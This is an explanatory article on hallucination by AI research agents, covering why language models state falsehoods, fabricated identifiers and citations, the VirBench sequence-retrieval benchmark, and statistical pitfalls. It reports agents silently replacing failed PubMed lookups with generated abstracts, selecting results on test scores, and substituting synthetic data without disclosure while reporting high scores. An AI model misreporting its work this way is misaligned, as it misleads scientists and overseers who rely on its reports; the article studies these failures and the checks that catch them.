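# Hallucination in AI-driven scientific research: how agents err, what reviewer agents catch, and why autonomy is limited to checkable problems

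## What does hallucination mean when an AI agent does research?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is content that a system presents as fact, or as the result of work it did, when its sources, data or actions do not support it. Most people know the word from chatbots that make up a date or a quotation. It now matters in laboratories too, because biologists and other scientists give whole pieces of research to AI agents. A research agent is a language model (a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next) that works in a loop, using tools such as a code interpreter, scientific databases and a literature search, until the task is done. Like a chatbot without tools, it can be wrong about the world, but it can also be wrong about its own work, including which file it opened, which test it ran and what the result was.

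### One analysis, from question to report

Suppose a biologist wants to know which genes behave abnormally in spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and whether an existing drug might counteract the change. *The next paradigm in bioinformatics*, a 2026 review, uses this task to show how a team of agents would work. A supervising agent plans three steps: collecting existing research on SMN1 and SMN2, the two genes most closely tied to the disease; analysing data on gene expression (how active each gene is) from patients or disease models; and comparing the resulting pattern with drug databases. One agent then searches PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, while another searches the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), a public archive where laboratories deposit their measurements.

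The agent then writes a Python or R script to analyze the data. A typical dataset of this kind is a table with a row for each gene, a column for each tissue sample, and in each cell a count of the RNA fragments that came from that gene. The script loads the table, marks each column as patient or healthy control, and tests whether each gene's counts differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain. With some 20,000 genes, chance alone would produce about a thousand "significant" differences at the usual 5% threshold, so the script also has to correct for the number of tests. It outputs a list of genes with the size of each change and a corrected p-value. The model looks for genes in the list that work in the same pathway, connects them to the papers and writes a report.

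The model only produces text. When that text includes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result or error message to what the model reads next. The full record of messages, code, outputs and files is called the trace. The model also generates the final report as text, normally drawing on this record, but nothing in the system ensures that the report matches the trace.

Small mismatches between what an agent assumes and what exists are common. *StateMirror* (2026), a study of coding agents, confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls, more than 85% of which involved false assumptions about files or about names in Python code. A call to a missing file usually returns an error that reveals the mistake. Even so, when the agents recovered, they used a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens (word fragments) before a sound retry, and in 30.3% of episodes they never retried. An early mistake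 can also affect many later steps, because each output feeds the next step. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) treats this propagation as its own category of hallucination.

### The systems

Seven systems recur in the literature, covering different parts of the research loop. Two of them appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. Google's Co-Scientist mainly produces hypotheses. Its agents propose, criticise and refine ideas that compete in a tournament (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). Robin, from the startup FutureHouse, combines literature-search agents with a data-analysis agent called Finch, and people run the laboratory experiments in between. Robin's search for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, is a real example of the kind of analysis sketched above. Robin suggested an RNA-sequencing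 experiment on cells exposed to a candidate drug, and the data showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene already linked to the disease. Human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions, according to *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026).

*Biomni* describes a general-purpose biomedical agent from Stanford University, with tools, databases and protocols gathered by mining publications across 25 biomedical fields. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) reports a trial in which Biomni analysed gene activity in more than 336,000 cells from human embryonic tissue. Claude Science is a desktop application that Anthropic launched in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a coordinating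 agent with access to more than 60 scientific databases and a reviewer agent, a separate model run that checks the coordinating agent's claims.

*The more you automate, the less you see* describes the AI Scientist v2 as an open-source system for computer science that generates hypotheses, runs experiments and writes papers. Kosmos likewise runs a long investigation over many rounds of hypothesis and analysis, and the scientist receives its discoveries when the run is over. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, object to that arrangement. Their system, DiscoveryAgent, works autonomously on one hypothesis at a time and lets the scientist choose the next. Audit agents can answer questions about the stored trace.

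All seven are built on language models and share their potential to hallucinate. Google's researchers call this potential "intrinsic" to the models, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI*.

### Why language models state falsehoods fluently

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most fully developed explanation. It has two parts, one for each stage of training.

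In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the statistics of a large body of text. Suppose that text contains no errors whatever. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-fitted model should still produce some, and they do it by way of an easier task: given a plausible statement, say whether it is valid. Any language model can double as a classifier for this task, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. So where true and false statements look alike to the classifier, the model cannot confine itself to the true ones. In symbols,

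$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is how often the classifier is wrong on an even mix of valid statements and random errors ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. For a birthday, the two subtracted terms are small because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one and ordinary pretraining reduces δ.

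Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday. For arbitrary facts like this, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we would expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. GEO dataset accession numbers and the page ranges of little-read papers seem to be the same sort of fact.

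The second half of the argument concerns later training, which ought to teach the model to abstain when it is unsure. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave abstention no credit. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1−*t*) points, a guess scores *p* − (1−*p*)·*t*/(1−*t*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

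*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version published in *Nature* in April 2026, gives examples of this incentive. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, in which the model generates two answers and abstains unless they agree. The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have reason to leave it out.

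*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the incentive account alongside a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program with a table of known facts and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are closer than they sound, because such a program avoids falsehood by declining most questions, and a research agent that did the same would be of little use.

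Newer experiments support parts of this account. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten fairly small models just before they produced the first word of a response. They compared each model's score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin an admission of ignorance. The gap between the scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well (an average of 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components in the earlier layers increased the tendency to answer,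 and later ones counteracted it too weakly. These results suggest that the models often answered despite having a usable internal signal that the question was unanswerable.

Lack of knowledge does not explain every hallucination. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight model configurations without web search, and many errors persisted even when the model answered questions about the relevant facts correctly in isolation. The researchers attribute these errors to frequent associations overriding the deciding detail. For example, a model may pick Einstein even when told that the physicist did *not* formulate special relativity. Models might similarly favor a much-studied gene in biology, but Hu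 and colleagues did not test that.

The cause of fabricated citations is less clear. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open-weight models at several stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the base models. This is consistent with the idea that training rewards answers that merely look well sourced. However, Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would concentrate where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Simply following the request for sources could explain the results equally well, and Naboulsi concludes that reward is "possibly, but not proven" the cause. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for research agents because scientists will nearly always ask them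 for references.

The wording of an answer is also a weak guide to whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 64.0%, but 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong too.

### Four ways for the report to be wrong

In the SMA analysis, the report might cite a nonexistent paper as evidence that a certain gene makes the disease milder. That is an invented reference, and an agent can invent a fact in the same way.

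Or the report might state that the agent removed low-quality samples before the test, when the trace contains no such command. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, calls this an action hallucination. It uses the term outcome hallucination for claiming success despite evidence that the task failed. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, describes one way such claims arise, in which the agent calls an invalid or outdated tool and continues as if the call had worked.

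An analysis can also run without an error and still give the wrong result. For example, if the script swaps the patient and control labels, every gene that is more active in patients appears less active, and the report accurately reflects that wrong output.

Finally, an agent can analyze the data correctly but draw a conclusion that the analysis doesn't support. For example, it correctly finds that a gene is more active in patients' nerve cells, then reports that the gene drives the disease. But the gene might also become more active in cells that are dying for some other reason.

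Strictly, "hallucination" covers the invented reference and the step that never ran, because both are fabrications. It does not cover the swapped labels, because the agent did compute the false result and the trace supports the claim. The overreaching conclusion is a borderline case. It is a hallucination if the agent states it as a finding, since the data do not support it, but proposing it as a hypothesis for the next experiment is ordinary science.

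This definition checks a claim against the record, whether or not the claim is true. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* similarly defines fabrication as claims unsupported by the evidence in the agent's recorded trajectory. By this test, an agent that reports a p-value it never calculated has hallucinated, even if the value is correct. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, prefer to test for confident incorrectness, which would include the swapped labels but not an error the agent admitted it was unsure about. Only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited define the term as a confident or plausible error, so two published "hallucination rates" may well count different things.

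Kim and colleagues also classify hallucinations by whether any rewording of the question produces the right answer. If one does, the knowledge was accessible in the model, and simple changes to the prompt can help. If none does, fixing the error probably requires outside information, and asking the agent again will tend to produce another wrong answer.

Someone checking an agent's work has to look for all four errors, whatever they are called, because a laboratory that spends six months on the wrong gene loses that time whichever error caused it. Each error needs a different check. A literature search exposes the invented paper, and a search of the trace exposes the missing step. Finding swapped labels requires reading the code against the sample descriptions or redoing the analysis, and judging the overreaching conclusion requires knowing what the experiment could have shown. According to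 the documentation in Anthropic's *Claude Science*, its reviewer checks claims against the execution record and does not re-run analyses, so a report that accurately repeats the output of a mislabelled analysis could pass that check.

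## How do wrong records, identifiers and citations get into an analysis?

In the SMA analysis, every result depends on the expression table the agent loads at the start. If the agent fetched data on a different disease, or only half of the patients' samples, the script would still run and the report would still match the trace. Agents make this sort of mistake by recalling an identifier from memory instead of looking it up, stopping partway through a large download, misapplying a filter, or filling in missing values when a tool fails.

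### Identifiers and references from memory

Biological databases give each gene, molecule, structure and dataset its own identifier, and analysis software uses these identifiers to fetch records. A wrong identifier often matches a real record for something else, in which case the software fetches that record and reports no error.

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gets identifiers wrong without access to a database. Their paper, *PRAXIS*, describes a set of biology agents from Shandong University that uses ordinary code to check identifiers and a reviewer step to check plans and results. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7, with no tools, to write structured records in five fields, then looked up the identifiers in public databases. They found errors in 13 of 30 drug records and 3 of 10 records on cryo-electron microscopy, a method for imaging frozen molecules. They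 found no errors in the other three fields, which were proteins, CRISPR gene editing and omics (large-scale measurements such as gene expression), with ten records each.

Most of the drug errors were close to the correct record. Six records had either the wrong entry in ChEMBL (a database of drug-like molecules) or the wrong tautomer (a version of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place). Four had the wrong stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space that distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image. Only three contained an invalid identifier: two had a bad DOI (the permanent identifier of a paper) and one had a ChEMBL number that doesn't exist.

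The difference between fields fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models err most on arbitrary facts they have rarely seen. Papers frequently mention well-known genes and proteins, often with their identifiers, while the ChEMBL number of a particular tautomer must be rare. But ten records are too few to show that a field is safe. A model that got one record in ten wrong would still get all ten right about 35% of the time.

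PRAXIS repairs a bad drug record by searching ChEMBL for the drug's name and replacing what the model recalled. Ma and colleagues report that it repaired all 13 automatically. They judged 12 of the repairs acceptable and sent the other to a person because the choice of tautomer was ambiguous. But every repair they list replaced a chemical structure or a ChEMBL number, so it is unclear what happened to the two invalid DOIs.

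References have the same problem. In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five free chatbots the abstracts of 40 medical articles and asked each chatbot for ten related references per article. They ran the tests between July and December 2025 on models that included Grok-2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash 2.5. Of the 2,000 references, 47.8% failed every applicable check: the DOI, the PubMed number, the Google Scholar link and whether the original article cited the same work. The failure rate ranged from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini.

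These are old models, and a current agent with a literature search should do much better. Gao and colleagues also asked each chatbot to confirm its identifiers, which did not appear to help. That result may be more lasting, because if a model checks an identifier using the same memory that produced it, it has nothing new to check against.

### Incomplete downloads and misapplied filters

An agent that looks everything up can still retrieve the wrong data. The best evidence comes from virology, where many projects start with a search of NCBI Virus, a public portal to viral genetic sequences run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). A virologist designing a diagnostic test might want every near-complete Ebola sequence collected from people in Africa during certain months, a search that takes a few clicks in a browser.

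This is much harder for a program, because the portal draws on several databases and NCBI's programming interfaces offer only some of its filters. They cannot filter by sequence length or collection date, for example, so an agent has to download a larger set and filter it. The main interface also returns at most 1,000 records at a time. There are more than 1.5 million records for influenza A and more than 9 million for SARS-CoV-2, so a full download takes thousands of requests, often fails partway and is hard to resume.

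*Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) introduces VirBench, a benchmark that tests how agents handle this. It has 120 queries covering 40 pathogens, 58 of them from a laboratory team that designs diagnostic tests. Each query uses one to nine filters, with a median of six. The researchers ran every query by hand in the web portal and recorded the number of matching sequences, which ranged from 0 to 3,226. Nearly all the queries include a latest release date, so newly added sequences don't change the answer.

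They then gave the queries to six systems, three times each, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected number exactly. The Claude and GPT models could search the web and run Python code. Biomni ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and Edison Analysis is a proprietary agent from Edison Scientific. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers told each system to use gget virus, a retrieval tool they had written.

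| System | Accuracy on its own | Accuracy with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025 and was already old when the paper appeared in June 2026, so its 16.9% is weak evidence of what a good agent can do now. GPT-5.5's 91.3% is more relevant, though that model also has successors. Biomni, which has a large collection of biomedical tools, scored less than six percentage points higher than the bare model it runs on, which suggests that many tools help little when none of them does the particular job.

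Accuracy dropped sharply once a query had more than three or four filters. Agents returned too few sequences when they stopped a download early or failed to combine all the batches, and too many when they applied filters wrongly. Almost any simple script would mishandle some records. One query was for influenza A sequences from Korea. Three sequences met all the conditions, but their location field was empty and their region field contained only "Asia". The country appeared only in the name of the virus, as in "A/Korea/426/1968(H2N2)".

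These mistakes can change a scientific conclusion. Laura Luebbert, one of the researchers, describes an example in a post published by Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 received the same request three times, for *Zaire ebolavirus* sequences from human patients in Africa, collected between 1 January and 20 June 2014, with a minimum length and a limit on unreadable bases. The correct number was 266, but the model returned 106, 15 and 5.

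The team used the sequences to build family trees of the virus. Because viruses accumulate mutations over time, researchers can use such a tree to estimate when the sampled viruses last had a common ancestor, and so roughly when an outbreak began. The correct set of sequences gave an estimate of January 2014, in line with earlier research. The set from the first run looked plausible but contained no sequences from Guinea, which moved the estimate to April 2014, and one of the other two sets gave an estimate of 1922.

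Anyone who knows the field would reject 1922 at once. April 2014 is more dangerous because it could easily end up in a paper, and a three-month error matters when estimating how long a virus spread undetected. The team also used sequences retrieved by Sonnet 4 to look for mutations in the parts of the virus that two antibody treatments target. The first run came close to the correct picture, the second missed most of the mutated positions, and the third highlighted different positions.

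Rerunning the query would have exposed Sonnet 4's problem, since 106, 15 and 5 cannot all be right. This check works less well on better models. Nasri and colleagues scored the consistency of each system's counts across the three runs, with 1 meaning identical. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 after rounding but was wrong almost 9% of the time, so it must usually have repeated the same wrong number. Comparing its runs would have missed most of those errors.

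### Replacing improvisation with a fixed tool

gget virus is a deterministic tool, meaning that the same query to the same version of the database always returns the same records. The agent no longer writes its own retrieval script. It translates the request into settings such as the virus, host and date range, and ordinary software does the rest.

The tool first downloads only the metadata (the descriptive fields attached to each sequence), using whatever filters NCBI's servers support. It then applies the remaining metadata filters, such as minimum length, on the user's computer to produce a list of matching records. If the query depends on more detailed information, such as whether a sequence includes a certain protein, the tool fetches the full database entries for those records and filters again. It downloads the sequences themselves only after this filtering. For all SARS-CoV-2 sequences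 released in 2025 that contain the surface protein, this leaves the user with 3.8 GB of data, compared with 284 GB for downloading everything and filtering afterwards.

Much of the remaining code handles the failures that cause agents to make mistakes. If a batch fails, the tool retries with a different batch size. If NCBI's server rejects a filter for a particular virus, which happens intermittently, the tool drops that filter from the request and applies it locally. According to the documentation for scverse's *gget virus*, the tool uses NCBI's prebuilt data packages for SARS-CoV-2 and influenza A. Its location filter searches the virus name as well as the location and region fields, so it finds the Korean sequences. The tool also writes a summary of the exact settings, the software version and any failed requests that a reviewer can check.

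With gget virus, all six systems reached at least 90.0% accuracy, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%. Most of the remaining errors came from how the agents used the tool. Some incorrectly refiltered correct results, while others read only part of a large file or chose the wrong settings. In 25 runs, GPT-5.2-pro did not follow the instruction to use gget virus and went back to other interfaces.

The benchmark somewhat favours gget virus, because the researchers took the web portal's answers as correct and built the tool to reproduce the portal's behaviour. If a laboratory entered the wrong country for a sample, the portal and the tool would both be wrong, and VirBench would mark the answer correct. The 99.7% figure therefore measures agreement with the portal rather than the quality of the data. The score also depends only on the number of sequences, so a set with one record missing and one wrong record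 added would pass. The accuracy figures also leave out timeouts and crashes, because the researchers reran or excluded runs that failed outright. None of these limitations comes close to explaining the rise from 16.9% to 92.8%.

Luebbert concedes that agents might not need such tools as models improve, and that the benefit of gget virus could approach zero in the very near future. The table gives some support for this, since the tool added 76 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 but only about 8 for GPT-5.5. In one run, GPT-5.5 found and used gget virus without being told about it, and that run gave its only correct answer in three attempts at the question.

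GPT-5.5 was still wrong in 8.7% of runs on its own, compared with 0.3% with the tool, so the tool removed nearly all of the remaining errors. Whether that holds for newer models is an open question. Luebbert also argues that an agent that can get the data through the portal may still be too slow, too expensive or too hard to audit for routine work. This argument seems stronger in the long run, because it applies even when the agent is right. A colleague can read and repeat a single gget virus command in a minute, whereas checking a long script that an agent improvised could take an afternoon.

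### When the lookup itself fails

An agent can have the right tool and still give an answer that does not come from it. *Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 workshop for 37 participants from the Gene Ontology Consortium, which maintains a widely used database of what genes do. In one exercise, participants asked an agent, Claude Code, to add abstracts to a table of papers listed by PubMed number. The agent had a PubMed tool for this purpose.

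Many participants noticed that the abstracts looked plausible but were not the real ones. The organisers later read the traces and found that the PubMed tool had sometimes failed to log in, perhaps because so many people were using it at once. The agent then switched to another interface, which cut off part of the results, and filled the gaps with text generated from its training data without telling the users.

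This is fabrication under the definitions used here. It is harder to spot than an invented reference because the PubMed numbers were real and some of the abstracts may have been too. The participants were professional curators who read papers for a living, but someone who had asked for 2,000 abstracts as input to another program would probably not have read them.

Carbon and colleagues recommend both giving agents lookup tools, so that they do not need to rely on memory, and running deterministic checks on their output before they finish. A check could, for example, compare each abstract with the one PubMed holds under the same number. The organisers had left out the checks to keep the workshop simple, expecting the lookup tools to be enough.

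PaperRaven, a tool Aaron Clauset released in November 2026 for assembling bibliographies, has this kind of check built in. According to Torres (2026) in *No. 034*, a model proposes papers, and ordinary code looks up each DOI in OpenAlex and Crossref, two large indexes of scholarly work. If the code can't confirm a paper, PaperRaven leaves it out, however relevant it seems. The tool also logs why it included or excluded each paper.

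The rule is strict and easy to apply, and it should stop nearly all invented references, though it will also exclude an occasional real paper that neither index lists. But an existing paper may not support the claim attached to it. Of the 13 drug-record errors in the PRAXIS results, a test of existence alone would probably have caught only the two invalid DOIs and the nonexistent ChEMBL number. In the other ten, a real or plausible entry was attached to the wrong molecule, and finding those errors requires comparing the entry with what the agent meant to look up.

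### How one early error spreads

*Mozi* (2026), a paper on agents for drug discovery, gives the example of an agent that picks a protein form that plays no part in the disease. The agent may then spend hours of computing time screening molecules against that form, and the results are worthless even if every calculation is correct. Data can also change as it passes between tools. Chemistry programs use many file formats, and *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends testing whether a molecule is still the same after an agent has passed it between them.

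*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, September 2026) describes a chemistry agent that asked a routine question: whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect, meaning one that affects the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee is concerned about what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

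Such an error could carry through to the final report. Suppose an agent has the wrong ChEMBL number for a molecule, as in the PRAXIS test, and the number belongs to a closely related molecule with no reported liver problems. The agent records the original molecule as safe for the liver, so it skips a search for toxicity studies, ranks the molecule above a safer one, and designs the next experiment around it. The final report cites a real database entry, and every step after the first follows reasonably from the earlier ones. A reader who checked only the ranking or the experimental design would find nothing wrong.

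Some simple arithmetic shows why long analyses are vulnerable. Suppose an analysis has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being correct, and that the steps are independent. The chance that all of them are correct is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

So about one analysis in three contains at least one error, although each step looks very reliable. If each step were 99% reliable, 82% of analyses would be error-free. For 90% to be error-free, each step would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

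Real agents violate the assumption that errors are independent, and they do so in both directions. Errors can cluster, for instance when a model misunderstands the question and gets many steps wrong in the same run, which leaves more of the other runs free of errors. If each of 20 steps is correct 98% of the time but nothing is known about how the errors are related, the chance of a fully correct analysis could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 60% if no run ever has more than one error, since 20 steps at 2% each then spoil 40% of runs, and 98% if all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs.

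The calculation also leaves out recovery. An agent that gets an error message can often retry, so a failed step need not spoil the result. Silent errors, like the incomplete Ebola sets, produce no message to prompt a retry. If a check after every step caught half of the errors and the agent fixed them, the success rate would in effect rise from 98% to 99% per step, and from 67% to 82% for the whole analysis.

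Finally, steps are not equally reliable, and not every error matters. A typo in a chart label is harmless, but the wrong set of sequences can invalidate all the later steps. If 19 of the 20 steps were 99.9% reliable and the other, near the start, were a VirBench query, the chance of a fully correct analysis would be about 17% with Claude Sonnet 4 working alone, 90% with GPT-5.5 working alone, and 98% with gget virus. When either model works alone, most of the risk comes from the query, so a check is most useful there. *Mozi* proposes a similar approach for drug discovery. It divides the work into stages and requires each stage's output to pass a quality check before the next begins.

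## How does an agent reach a wrong conclusion from correct data?

Even if the agent in the SMA analysis loads the right expression table, with every sample present and correctly labeled, it can still blame a gene that has nothing to do with the disease. It might test too many genes, let information about the answer leak into the analysis, keep only its best result, or claim more than the results support. Human researchers make these mistakes too, but an agent can run hundreds of analyses in an afternoon, so it has far more chances to find a result that looks good only by luck.

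### Running many tests

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, one test in 20 of a nonexistent effect will be "significant". That is tolerable for a single test, but a research agent usually runs more than one.

*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDaS, a Google system that searches smartwatch and phone data for biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease). Fifteen experts reviewed manuscripts by CoDaS and three other systems without knowing which system had written each one. One reviewer complained that Google's Data Science Agent had run 159 tests at p < 0.05 without correcting for how many it ran, which "fundamentally invalidates the primary claims".

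If none of the 159 effects were real, the expected number of significant results would be

$$159 \times 0.05 \approx 8$$

If 159 independent tests were run on pure noise at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95<sup>159</sup>, or more than 99.9%. The expected number of false positives would be about eight, so a report of eight biomarkers from these tests would look just like a report on pure noise.

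The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/159, or about 0.0003. It keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent, but it discards many real but weak effects. CoDaS uses a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own threshold. The threshold is still about 0.0003 for the smallest p-value, but rises to about 0.003 for the tenth smallest. The procedure aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the reported findings, on average.

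Neither correction measures the size of an effect. In a dataset of 7,497 people, CoDaS found that the variability of hourly phone unlocks had a correlation of 0.059 with depression (p < 0.01), which accounts for roughly 0.3% of the variation in depression between people. CoDaS rejected the correlation as trivial, but an agent that looked only at p-values would have kept it.

The 159 uncorrected tests came from a fixed Python program in Data Science Agent that loads the data, computes correlations and trains models. The language model only writes the report at the end. Presumably a programmer left out the correction, and the program will leave it out on every dataset. Deterministic tools therefore work well only when their fixed procedure is right, as it is in gget virus. The language model could have noticed the problem when it wrote the report, but evidently did not.

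### Letting the answer into the analysis

Analysts normally fit a predictive model to one part of the data, the training set, and measure its accuracy on another, the test set. In data leakage, information from the test set or about the value the model is meant to predict reaches the model, making it look more accurate than it is.

The clearest case in the CoDaS study involves insulin resistance. The researchers measured it with a score calculated from fasting glucose and fasting insulin, so they barred both as predictors. But the system then proposed the square of glucose, which carries the same information. In a run with key safeguards switched off, variables like this raised the share of variation the model explained to 96.3%, compared with 38.9% for the full system.

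Squared glucose passed 10 of CoDaS's 11 statistical checks. Most of those checks test whether an association is strong and stable. A variable derived from the outcome it is meant to predict will have such an association, so an obvious leak can do better on these checks than a real discovery. The full system rejected squared glucose only because one of its agents examined where the variable came from.

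Other leaks are easier to miss. Reviewers faulted Biomni for filling in missing values before splitting the data, which lets the test set influence the training set. Data Science Agent named triglycerides as the best predictor of metabolic syndrome, a condition that doctors diagnose partly by measuring triglycerides. CoDaS's top candidate for depression, irregular sleep duration, may also involve a partial leak, because the depression questionnaire includes a question about sleep. In a separate review by 12 clinicians, 11 rated the validity of this association 4 or 5 out of 5, and the other rated it 1 because of the overlap. Kim, Rahman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend outcome measures that separate sleep from mood.

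### Keeping the best result

Even with clean data, an agent can mislead by running many analyses and reporting only the best result. Suppose 20 models each classify 70% of patients correctly in the long run. On a test set of 100 patients, some will do better than others by luck, and if their errors are independent, the best will score about 78% on average. A paper that reports only that model's score overstates its accuracy by about eight percentage points. This is why researchers are supposed to choose a model first and use the test set once, at the end.

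Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University tested whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, follow this rule. Both systems carry out machine-learning projects from plan to finished paper. The researchers invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes according to a fixed rule, so that they controlled the data and knew what an honest result would look like. They looked for four pitfalls: post-hoc selection, data leakage, biased benchmark choice and biased metric choice.

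To test for post-hoc selection, researchers took five experiments from each project, ranked in the same order by their training, validation and test scores, and had the system's own selection step pick one. (Validation data is kept separate from training and test data and used to compare models.) They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test set would have chosen as before. Instead, Agent Laboratory chose the original best experiment in 78.5% of 200 trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it, and The AI Scientist v2's rate fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, which now had the best test score, 49% of the time. It had never chosen that experiment before.

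This is good evidence that both systems select on test scores. We can't use it to estimate how exaggerated the results in any particular paper are, because the researchers created the conflict between the scores and tested the selection step separately. The fault is also partly in the design, since both systems show the test scores to the model that makes the choice. Hiding those scores until after the choice would help, but switching to a better model might not.

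### Changing the data without saying so

To test for leakage, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah secretly gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the sequences. A method without leakage should then score no more than about 80% or 70% on the test set, so a much higher score suggests leakage. They ran each system 20 times.

Neither system leaked test data under the researchers' definition. Kasirzadeh (2025) said in a short talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that the systems peeked at test data, but the written results include no such case.

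In five runs of the experiment, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the full benchmark with a smaller sample or with a dataset it had generated itself. It scored 100% in three of these runs and 97.48% in a fourth, while the fifth score was unremarkable. Only some of its papers disclosed the change. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither paper mentioned it.

In the log for one of these runs, Agent Laboratory wrote that it used a synthetic dataset to make prototyping faster. Human programmers often do this too, but they then run the real data. An agent that reports the prototype's score as the result has made a false claim about its own work, which is a hallucination under the definition used here. The 100% scores looked suspicious only because the researchers knew about the false labels, and someone reading one of these papers would just have seen an excellent result.

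The remaining two tests gave mixed results. In the benchmark test, the systems could choose from 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 was given the best existing score for each dataset, 47.1% of its choices were from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% without the scores. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, whatever the order. Choosing this way is poor study design, but it does not make the results look better than they are.

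For the metric test, the researchers defined two equally valid accuracy scores, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. They then corrupted the labels so that one score came out lower. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape score in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, including the 10 in which it was the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported both scores in 22 of 40 runs and often switched to measures of its own, such as training loss. The researchers found unexplained metric choices but no evidence of deliberate misuse.

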